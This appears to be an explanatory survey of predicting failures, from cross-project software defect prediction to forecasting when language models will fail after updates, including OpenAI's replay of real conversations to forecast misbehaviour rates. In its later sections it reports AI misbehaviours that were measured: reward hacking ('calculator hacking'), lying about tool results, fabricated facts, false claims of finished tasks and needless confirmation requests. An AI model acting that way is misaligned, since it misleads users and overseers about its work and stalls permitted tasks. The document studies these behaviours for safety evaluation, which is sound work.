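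A predictor trained on Firefox worked well on Internet Explorer, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. One trained on Internet Explorer did poorly on Firefox, with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04. The two programs are both web browsers and are similar in size, at 3.2 million and 2.3 million lines of code.

For every 100 defective parts of Firefox, then, the predictor flagged about 7 parts, of which 4 were really defective. It judged nearly all of Firefox to be safe. Its scores may all have been too low but still ranked the parts usefully. The slides don't include an AUROC, which would settle this.

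Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that borrowing a defect predictor from a project in the same field, or with the same development process, does not lead to accurate predictions. Some similarities had opposite effects on different measures. For example, when both projects used code reviews, precision and recall tended to be higher and accuracy lower.

### Selecting and mixing the training data

Other researchers replied that developers should be more selective about the training data they take from other projects. In 2009, Turhan and colleagues proposed selecting individual modules instead of whole projects. For each module in the new project, their filter finds the ten most similar modules from other projects, and the predictor trains only on those. In a later comparison of 24 methods, the filter did well on standard measures, but few predictions by any method scored above 0.75 on all three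 of precision, recall and accuracy.

Predictors that score single changes may not need carefully selected training data. *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models* (Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues, 2015) compared several ways of using data from other projects to predict defects, across 11 open-source projects. According to a later review in *Cross-project online just-in-time software defect prediction* (Tabassum, Minku and Feng, 2022), pooling the data from all the other projects worked about as well as training on the project's own data, and selecting by similarity was no better than pooling.

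Majumder, Krishna and Xia (2019), in *How to GENERALize Across Many Software Projects?*, looked for a single project whose defect predictor would work for all the others. They grouped 756 GitHub projects by similar features and, in each group, picked the project whose predictor worked best on the other members. They then compared these winners at the next level up. This process selected one predictor for all 756 projects, which did at least as well as the earlier transfer methods they compared it with.

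This doesn't directly contradict the 3.4%, since Majumder and colleagues looked for the best predictor, while Zimmermann's team counted how many met a fixed standard. Majumder's team also used different features, relying heavily on how people had worked on the code, such as how many developers had changed a file and how experienced they were. In both studies, though, the choice of source project mattered a great deal, and the only way to find a good source is to try it on projects with known bugs.

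Most of these experiments trained a predictor once and never updated it. Tabassum and colleagues instead processed changes from 9 company projects and 10 open-source ones one at a time, as they arrive in practice. They accounted for label delay and updated the predictors whenever a new label came in. They measured performance by the G-mean, the square root of the product of recall on buggy changes and recall on clean ones. A predictor that flags every change, or none, scores zero.

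Predictors trained on both the project's own changes and other projects' changes did best. In the early months, they beat predictors trained only on the project's own changes by up to 54 percentage points, though such a large gap is easiest to achieve when the project has almost no data of its own. More surprisingly, the mixed data also reduced or prevented sudden drops in performance later on, with gains of up to 37 points. Such drops may be a sign of concept drift. Buggy changes are rare, so a project needs a long time to collect enough new ones for its predictor to recover without outside data, and other projects can supply some in the meantime.

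The data borrowed from other projects helped only when combined with fresh data from the project itself. A predictor trained beforehand on other projects and never updated did no better than one trained on the project's own data. Training a separate classifier for each project and combining their votes didn't help either.

### The cost of a missed bug

Rahman and colleagues found in 2012 that predictors borrowed from other projects look much more competitive when judged by how many bugs they find within a fixed amount of inspection than by precision and recall. Precision and recall measure how well a predictor classifies code, but reviewers care about how many bugs they find for their effort.

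*Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) tested whether that holds more widely, using 26 published methods and three measures of cost. On average, treating all code as defective did better than the published methods. Only one of the 26 did significantly better than this baseline, on one of the three measures and one of the two datasets.

The choice of costs explains some of this. One of the measures is

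cost = (false alarms + 15 × missed bugs) / number of code units,

because a bug that reaches users costs at least 15 times as much as an unnecessary inspection. With these prices, inspecting a unit with a risk r saves 15r on average and wastes 1 − r, so it pays whenever r is above 1/16, or about 6%. In the larger of Herbold's datasets, 34% of the units had bugs. Inspecting everything there costs 0.66 per unit. A predictor that misses a quarter of the bugs costs 15 × 0.25 × 0.34, or about 1.29 per unit, even if it never raises a false alarm. To beat "inspect everything", it would have to miss fewer than 13% of the bugs.

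That comparison has little to do with prioritized testing, in which nobody can inspect everything. Herbold also used a more relevant measure, the share of bugs that reviewers find in the top-ranked 20% of the code. On this measure, too, at most one of the 26 methods significantly beat the baseline. Ranking files by size alone also does about as well as most published methods for borrowing. Like the difficulty scores for AI tasks, file size is a simple baseline that a complicated predictor should have to beat.

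Herbold's ranking of the methods by cost did not correlate with an earlier ranking by AUROC and similar measures. Developers who had used the earlier ranking to pick a method would have done no better on cost than if they had picked at random.

### Edited code and retrained models

It makes sense that defect predictors age slowly in a mature project, because editing one file leaves the others unchanged. If a neglected part of the program has produced ten bugs, whatever made it fragile is still there after an edit elsewhere. The features used to describe a change also keep their meaning, since a count of 500 added lines measures the same thing in any year.

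A neural network uses the same weights to produce the railway assistant's answers about refunds and timetables, rather than separate files for each, so fixing one could make the other worse. Retraining could change the risk of failure on any input. The 2 points that OpenStack's later predictors lost to age are therefore no guide to how much a failure predictor for an AI model loses when developers retrain the model once.

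The closest equivalent in software to a retrained AI model's new failures is a bug with an outside cause, where correct code that nobody edited stops working because something it depends on has changed. A predictor that looks only at edits can't foresee such bugs, but they made up only 11.3% of the reports in OpenStack. After developers retrain an AI model, every new failure on an old question is of this kind, because only the model has changed.

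Label delay doesn't affect AI testers who can check an answer as soon as the model gives it, as with a maths problem. It does affect testers who learn about failures from users' complaints, just as it affected the developers with the encryption bugs. A customer who gets the wrong platform number will complain that day, but one who gets plausible, bad advice about a medicine may never connect the harm with the chatbot. Without those complaints, the predictor will learn to classify questions about medicines as safe.

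AI testers can also measure ageing more directly than software engineers can. A developer submits a given change once, to the project as it stands that day, so a study of ageing always compares different changes made at different times. It can't fully separate a shift in the kinds of changes developers make from a shift in what makes a change risky. Testers who have kept the old version of an AI model can run the same inputs through both versions, several times if the outputs vary by chance, and measure how much each input's risk of failure has changed.

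## Using a predictor on another model or a new version

Running every input through both versions would show exactly what an update changed, but it would take more runs than testing only the new version on every input. Testers would rather reuse what they already have, such as a predictor fitted to a different model, the test records of older models or the old version's answers. Each of these helps in some cases, but testers usually need some results from the new model to find out whether it will help in theirs.

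### From an open model to a closed one

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clotho*, describe a predictor for developers who put many inputs through the same instruction, such as correcting the spelling in a sentence. Like a probe, it uses the target's activations at the end of the prompt. But a probe learns a direction that separates failures from successes, while Clotho learns only where the successes are. It fits a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the activations of inputs that the model handles correctly:

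p(h) = Σ w_k · N(h; m_k, C_k), summed over the clusters k.

Here h is the activation vector (compressed, initially to ten numbers), N is the normal distribution, and w_k, m_k and C_k are the weight, centre and spread of cluster k. The risk score is −log p(h), so an input far from every cluster of past successes gets a high score.

Using several clusters matters because successes can fall into separate groups. In one task, the models had to repair broken JSON, a common data format. A predictor with a single cluster gave high risk scores to a whole group of inputs the model could repair, only because they were far from the main group.

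Clotho starts with about ten hand-written inputs that the model gets right, then selects ten more at a time for a person to label. Half of these could belong to more than one cluster, and the other half are as different as possible from everything labelled so far. An input counts as a success if the model answers it correctly in more than half of ten runs. After 500 labels, or 5.4% of the inputs on average, the AUROC averaged 0.716 over eight tasks and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared with 0.655 for the single-cluster predictor. Individual results ranged from 0.57 (Mistral labelling parts of speech) to 0.91 (Gemma finding syntax errors in code).

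Yoon and colleagues also used the scores from the open models to rank inputs for three commercial models, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On average, the 100 inputs ranked riskiest contained 42.5 failures, compared with 18.7 in a random 100, a lift of 2.3. The top 500 contained about 156 failures, compared with 95 in a random 500, a lift of 1.6.

These averages cover very different results:

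| Task | Predictor fitted to | Used on | Failures in the top 500 | Failures in a random 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | Gemma 2 9B | Claude Haiku | 187.4 | 58.5 |
| Adding the odd numbers in a list | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | 242.1 | 103.3 |
| Adding the odd numbers in a list | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o mini | 103.4 | 103.3 |
| Repairing JSON | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 14.9 |

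Only two of the 72 combinations of task, open model and commercial model did worse than random testing, and both used Mistral's predictor for JSON. On Mistral itself, that predictor was the best of the three for this task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with Mistral's success rates. They had almost no correlation with the success rates of GPT-4o mini and Gemini. Mistral's predictor for parts of speech had a correlation of only 0.14 on Mistral but 0.23 on GPT-4o mini. This fits the hypothesis that predictors carry over to other models when they capture difficulty the models share, rather than weaknesses peculiar to one model.

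It also means that testers can't pick an open model by how well the predictor works on it. For adding odd numbers, Gemma gave the best ranking for Claude Haiku and a useless one for GPT-4o mini. To find out which open model suits their target, testers have to run the target on some inputs and check its answers.

### A hundred results from a new model

If testers have to check some of the new model's answers anyway, they can also give those results to the predictor. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) trained one predictor for many models. For each question, the predictor receives features of the question's text and a list of which of about 100 reference questions the model answered correctly. The training data comes from older models that have already answered thousands of questions, and a new model has to answer only the reference questions. If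 it gets most of the arithmetic ones wrong, for example, the predictor can estimate a higher risk of failure on similar questions.

In one test, a predictor trained on OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5 Turbo was used on four versions of GPT-4. On familiar kinds of questions, it did nearly as well as predictors trained on about 21,000 of each GPT-4 version's own results. A random set of reference questions usually worked as well as one chosen by more elaborate methods.

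On new kinds of questions, every predictor did much worse, even those fitted to the new model's own results. The main features came from text embeddings, which were a poor guide to unfamiliar questions, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests on new benchmarks. When Pacchiardi and colleagues held out all the arithmetic questions, one version of the predictor had an AUROC below 0.4, worse than guessing. On some other kinds of questions, ignoring the new model's 100 results and using only the older models' records would have worked better.

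Coding agents have two parts that developers can change separately: the language model and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend the Rasch model to agents by splitting ability in two:

log-odds of success = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − β(task).

This lets them predict results for an untested combination of model and scaffold, as long as each has appeared in other agents. The AUROC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Predictions based only on the share of other agents that had solved each task had AUROCs of 0.852 and 0.839.

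As with Krsteski and Meyer's pooled records, the higher AUROC comes from knowing that some agents are better than others. That doesn't help testers choose tasks for one new agent, because the formula then ranks tasks by β alone, which gives almost the same order as ranking them by the share of other agents that failed. The θs help predict how many tasks the new agent will fail, but they save little money. Knowing an agent's two parts helped estimate its ability about as much as running ten random tasks, which would cost $7 to $10 based on Ge and colleagues' figure of $350 to $500 for a full run on SWE-bench Verified. The method can't be used on a newly trained model, because the model has no θ yet.

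Some methods, such as those in *DISCO* (2025) and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), use earlier models' results to predict only a new model's overall score. An overall score doesn't show testers which inputs to run, but research on these methods has found a problem that probably affects predictions for single inputs too. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks and found that all of them depend on the new model being similar to the old ones. They fail on models stronger than any in the training data, which are the models people most want to know about.

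One reason may be that the reference questions become too easy. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that a fixed set may contain too few questions near the limit of a new model's ability. If the model gets 99 of 100 right, its weaknesses have to be inferred from a single failure. The paper proposes generating harder questions on demand. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested predictions for 27 newly released models, based only on older models' scores and one, five or ten benchmark scores from the new model. Adding a few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than adding more old models did.

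### Reusing a search for failures

In the humanoid experiment, testers only had to find a bad starting pose. Finding a car's failures takes a longer search, because the car may hit a pedestrian only after a particular sequence of movements. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, trained a neural network to control a simulated pedestrian so that a simulated car would hit it. The network received a reward for each collision and a small penalty for unlikely movements, because an accident that requires bizarre behaviour matters less.

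Developers normally repeat this training whenever they change the car's software. Corso and Kochenderfer tried to reuse the old networks in four series of systems, two with cars and two with agents that move around a grid. In one car series, each version improved on the last as the car's blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. In the other, the cars' blind spots pointed in different directions.

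The simplest approach was to take the network trained on the previous system and retrain only its last layer. At the start, this network found more failures than a new one, but in three of the four series it ended up worse than a network trained from scratch for the same amount of time. A likely reason is that the unchanged layers had learned features that suited only the old system.

Keeping all the old networks and learning when to use each one worked better. The value of a movement in situation s is then

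Q(s) = w₀(s) · Q_new(s) + Σ w_i(s) · Q_i(s), summed over the old networks i,

where the weights add up to 1 and Q_new is a network trained from scratch. In situations where the old networks are misleading, the weight can move to the new one. For the steadily improving car, this sometimes reached the from-scratch level in less than a tenth of the training steps. For the grid agents with very different weaknesses, it took longer than starting over, until the researchers also let it learn how to transform the old solutions. (If a new grid is a mirror image of an old one, for example, the old solution works once someone flips it.)

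Testers of language models could use the same design by feeding the old predictor's score into a new predictor and using fresh results to set the score's weight. The old score is likely to help less as the target improves. In both series of improving systems, the head start shrank over time, probably because later versions had fewer failures left to find.

### Answers that an update breaks

An update can raise a model's average score and still break answers that used to be right. A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

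NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right).

Researchers have studied negative flips in image classifiers and language processing since 2021. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter, a small add-on to a language model, to reduce negative flips.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested whether it is possible to predict which answers will flip after an update. It covered six updates of open models that had 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not use long reasoning. Five were ordinary updates: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. The paper treated the sixth, Llama 2 to 3, separately because the new version was much stronger.

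Each version answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token. The table gives the lowest and highest results for the five ordinary updates. The last three columns give AUROCs for using low confidence to predict flips. On multiple-choice questions, confidence is the probability of the chosen option, and on the other benchmarks it is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

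| Benchmark | Correct old answers | Negative flips | Flip rate | Old version's confidence | New version's confidence | New version's confidence, correct old answers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 826–1,245 | 217–365 | 25–29% | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 126–147 | 38–61 | 29–47% | 0.65–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 559–1,196 | 31–132 | 3–24% | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
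| MATH (harder maths) | 449–3,437 | 115–248 | 5–55% | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| HumanEval (code) | 43–125 | 10–17 | 10–25% | 0.44–0.64 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 |
| MBPP (code) | 121–296 | 17–40 | 10–14% | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 |

A surprisingly large share of answers flip between right and wrong from one model version to the next. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by only 2.1 percentage points, or about 63 questions, but 365 correct answers became wrong and about 428 wrong ones became right.

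Some of these flips probably happen because the old version guessed correctly by chance. A model that guesses among GPQA's four options is right a quarter of the time, and the old versions got only 28% to 33% of the questions right. If the new version guesses again on the questions the old one guessed correctly, it will get about three in four of them wrong, even if it is no worse overall.

Chance also matters when models sample their answers, as chatbots usually do. Suppose a model solves each problem in a test 80% of the time, both before and after an update. If testers run each version once, about 20% of the problems the old version solved will appear to be new failures, although the model is no less likely to solve them. Always choosing the most probable token removes this randomness, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can still reverse their order. Sheng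 and Lu cite a 2026 study by Cacioli, who recommends sampling each version repeatedly and counting only reliable changes.

### Predicting flips before running the new version

Testers already have the old version's confidence if they saved it during earlier tests. It predicts flips well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on mathematics, at 0.54 to 0.70. Lucky guesses may partly explain the MMLU-Pro result, because a model has low confidence when it guesses, and the new version can easily miss a question that the old one guessed correctly.

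On HumanEval, AUROC ranges from 0.44 to 0.64, but these tests are too small to show much. The smallest has 10 flips among 43 correct old answers. In 95% of tests that size, a score with no predictive value would get an AUROC between about 0.3 and 0.7. So none of the HumanEval results is clearly different from guessing, though a moderately useful score could easily have produced them too.

A rule learned from ordinary updates can also fail when the new version is much stronger. In the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the AUROC on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, meaning the answers Llama 2 was most confident in were the most likely to flip. Testers who started with the least confident answers would have done worse than by choosing at random.

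Sheng and Lu did not try any signal that measures how hard a question is for other models. If shared difficulty persists across updates, it could predict flips better than the confidence of a single old version, and testers could calculate it before the new version exists.

Developers can also try to forecast flips from the update. When they fine-tune a model on new examples, it may forget how to answer old ones. According to Sheng and Lu, *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) uses associations between new and old examples to forecast which ones a model will forget. If training a model to answer one kind of date question has made it get certain sums wrong before, those sums are worth checking the next time.

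In a 2026 study, Jin and Ren extended this to a table with a row for each task the model might learn and a column for each old example. Each entry records how much the model forgets that example after learning that task. A few patterns account for most of the table, so developers who know some of the entries for a new task can estimate the rest, much as a film service predicts someone's ratings from a few they have already given.

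To build such a table, developers have to fine-tune the model many times and record what it forgets. That works for a series of small, separate changes, but moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 changed far more than one task, and testers outside the company see only the finished model. Sheng and Lu therefore conclude that these forecasts don't apply directly to ordinary releases.

### Signals that need the new version's answers

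The new version's confidence predicts flips better than the old version's in most of these tests. Sheng and Lu checked whether other signals improve on it by fitting one logistic regression to the new confidence alone and another to the new confidence plus a second signal. They tested both regressions by five-fold cross-validation and took the difference in AUROC as the second signal's added value. Shi and Assunção used a similar approach to measure what predictors add to task difficulty.

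One of the signals is likelihood drift:

drift = (log P_new(answer) − log P_old(answer)) / number of tokens,

where the answer is the one the new version wrote. The drift is large when the new version gives an answer that the old version would have considered unlikely. Other signals compare the two versions' probabilities for every possible next token, or the angle between their internal states.

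On multiple-choice questions, signals such as the old version's margin between its top two options rarely improved the predictions. On MATH, likelihood drift raised the AUROC by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and barely changed it for the other two. On MBPP, it raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.10 for four of the five. Combining several signals was rarely better than using the best one alone.

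But testers have to know which signal is best. Sheng and Lu identified the useful signals by checking them against flips from the update they were studying, and they also fitted each logistic regression to some of those flips. Testers won't have the flips for a new release until they have tested it, so someone still has to fit the method to one update and try it on the next.

More importantly, all these signals require running the new version, so they can't predict failures before testing. Like follow-up questions, they can only reduce the work of judging answers, which is already almost nothing on a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key or on code with automatic tests. One variant of likelihood drift takes less compute because the new version only scores the old version's answer, but it still requires a pass through the new model for every question.

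On MMLU-Pro, the change in the probabilities of the answer options had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 for identifying flips from right to wrong. This is less impressive than it looks. If the old answer is known to be right and there is only one right option, any different answer must be wrong, so comparing the two answers would identify every flip with certainty. Sheng and Lu recognise this and report the measure separately from their predictors.

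When nobody knows which old answers were right, the AUROC of the new version's confidence on MMLU-Pro falls from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence indicates that the new version may be wrong, but not whether the old version was right.

For Qwen3, about 1,692 of the new version's 3,000 answers were wrong, but only 365 of those were flips. The old version had also got the other 1,327 wrong. Suppose testers had a perfect error detector that flagged only the wrong answers. A randomly chosen flip would rank above the 1,308 correct answers and tie with the 1,327 old errors, which gives an AUROC of (1,308 + 0.5 × 1,327)/2,635, or 0.75. That is well below the 0.85 that the new version's confidence reaches when testers know which old answers were correct.

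Some comparisons between versions lose less predictive power without that knowledge. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, the AUROC on MBPP fell only from 0.74 to 0.72 for likelihood drift, but from 0.76 to 0.61 for the new confidence. For Gemma on the same benchmark, though, the AUROC of likelihood drift fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

### Sending risky questions back to the old version

After release, a company that keeps the old version running can use these signals to choose which version answers each question. The old version answers the questions with the highest risk of a flip, and the new version answers the rest. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending 10% of the questions to the old version each time.

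| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired, using a comparison of versions | Flips repaired, using the new version's confidence | Change in accuracy, using the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

All but one of these methods repaired more flips than sending a random 10% of questions back to the old version. But the old version also gets some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, and in two of the three cases this cancelled the benefit. With Gemma, the method sent 16 of the 164 problems back to the old version, which repaired five flips and lost about two correct new answers, a gain of three problems. Sheng and Lu chose the comparison for each case after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose beforehand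 would probably do worse.

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure for a company whose customers rely on particular answers. If the railway assistant has always given the right advice about wheelchair access, the harm from getting it wrong in a new version can outweigh the benefit of a new correct answer about luggage. If the list of such questions is short, the company can run all of them on each new version before release and doesn't need a predictor for them.

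## Estimating how often a new version will fail

Before releasing a new version, a developer needs to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. This overall rate determines how many users will encounter a failure, though it doesn't show which answers the update broke (the negative flips). Testers can estimate the rate from prompts on which earlier versions failed, or from a random sample of recent conversations.

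Prompts that caused failures before will usually cause many again, but the failure rate on them is not the rate in ordinary use. Importance sampling could correct for this only if testers knew how much more often each prompt appears in the test than in ordinary use, and nobody knows that for a collection of past incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes such a collection, called Challenging Prompts, and warns that its error rates don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content on 3.9% of these prompts, but in only 0.09% of its ordinary responses.

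Developers can still use the collection to compare versions, but a lower score does not always mean fewer failures in use. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of challenging prompts that produced sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in ordinary use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 responses.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI published a test of the alternative. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations with the new model in five steps:

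1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current version. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new version writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. For each known kind, a language model with fixed instructions grades the responses. The share it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast.
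5. After release, the same grader marks real responses from the new version, which shows how good the forecast was.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason before they answer and were released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All the conversations were from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and the sample excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The team forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

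### Ordinary traffic against past failures

Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories, all of them disallowed content. Nine categories and three updates give 27 cases in which each method could predict whether a rate would rise or fall.

| Actual change in the rate | Cases | Correct from ordinary traffic | Correct from Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
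| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Ordinary traffic predicted the large changes much better, and those matter most to a developer. On the small changes, neither method did much better than chance. However, nobody knows before release which changes will be large, and over all 27 cases ordinary traffic was right 20 times and the other method 16 times.

Three of the collection's six misses on large changes were ties. No version produced any extremist content on the challenging prompts, so the collection couldn't be used to predict a direction, although the rate in use varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000. Without the extremism cases, ordinary traffic still did better, predicting the direction of nine of the ten large changes compared with the collection's seven, but its lead comes from only two cases, both about violent crime.

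Challenging Prompts is a hand-selected collection, not a learned predictor, so the comparison tests the principle of selecting inputs by past failure. A trained failure predictor might do better, as it did in the humanoid experiment, but Williams and colleagues didn't test one.

They also converted the collection's scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to the scores and actual rates of the three earlier versions (on logarithmic scales). GPT-5.4 failed on none of the non-violent crime prompts, so the forecast for that category was 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses, far below the actual rate of 11.4. The forecast from ordinary traffic was 12.0. Ordinary traffic gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't count this as a confirmed result, because it corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

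### Assuming that nothing changes

A developer can also forecast without running anything, by assuming that the new version will misbehave as often as the old one. This forecast was hard to improve on. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Old version in use | Forecast from ordinary traffic | New version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
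| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. Simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Simulation was closer to the truth in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This makes sense because the old rate is almost right when the rate changes little, while simulation adds its own errors.

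With so few categories, one of them can decide the result. The scoring gives more weight to common misbehaviour, and the most common category was "fabricated facts", which covers statements the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. Without that category, simulation would have had the better average. An earlier analysis made simulation look better (p = 0.20) because it used 74 instead of the correct 267.7 for the old version's rate of fabricated facts.

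The team reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is easier to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay so. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with the old version's rates. The typical size of the errors is more informative, and OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the median error at a factor of 1.5.

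The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release. The team didn't look at the actual rates until the next day, so they couldn't have influenced the final forecasts. But those forecasts relied on a more realistic simulation than a developer deciding in March would have had.

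### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted.

No earlier GPT-5 release had shown the behaviour, so a predictor trained on those releases' failures would have had no examples of it to learn from. Ordinary conversations could still bring it out, because all it took was an occasion for GPT-5.1 to use its browser. Looking back, Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have caught the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is one example of a fairly common misbehaviour, so it is little evidence of how well the audit would find a rare one.

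For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A forecast that reused the old rate of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of only about 3.

### Changed inputs and an unrealistic test environment

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new version different messages, or because the new version behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. After release, testers can separate these errors by also replaying the new version's own conversations:

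forecast ÷ actual rate = (simulated rate on old conversations ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ actual rate)

All the rates here are for GPT-5.4. In the first ratio, only the conversations differ, so it measures input shift. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference must come from the test environment or from chance. The two errors can partly cancel if one makes the estimate too high and the other makes it too low.

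The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. If they are right, this is good for the method, because engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can foresee what users will ask.

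But the small effect of input shift may not last. These updates came within months of one another and changed little about how people used the product. A new tool or a much more capable model could lead people to make requests that appear in no old conversation, and the team warns against assuming that the method will still work after such a change. Even without one, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within one version's life than between versions. Users may not have caused this variation, because OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Still, the team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations, much as McIntosh and Kamei advise for fast-moving software projects.

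A realistic environment is harder to build for agents, because their next step depends on files, websites and programs that keep changing. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. The OpenAI team therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 recorded tasks from employees' coding agents. At first, a model asked to pick the real recording from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original recording, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 such tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as the previous model, GPT-5.6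 Sol.

Companies that build on other firms' models use simulation more modestly. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, which take less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a badly configured server. But by the rule of three, 100 conversations without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 3%. Nubank still relies on results from live customers to decide what to deploy.

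### Public conversations for outside testers

Only the developer has the private conversations, so the OpenAI team also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 each wrote a new final response for 100,000 of the conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

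Outside testers usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When the grader judged without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looks more closely at where public data fall short. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But for six categories related to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the raw prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme ratios probably account for much of this difference. WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

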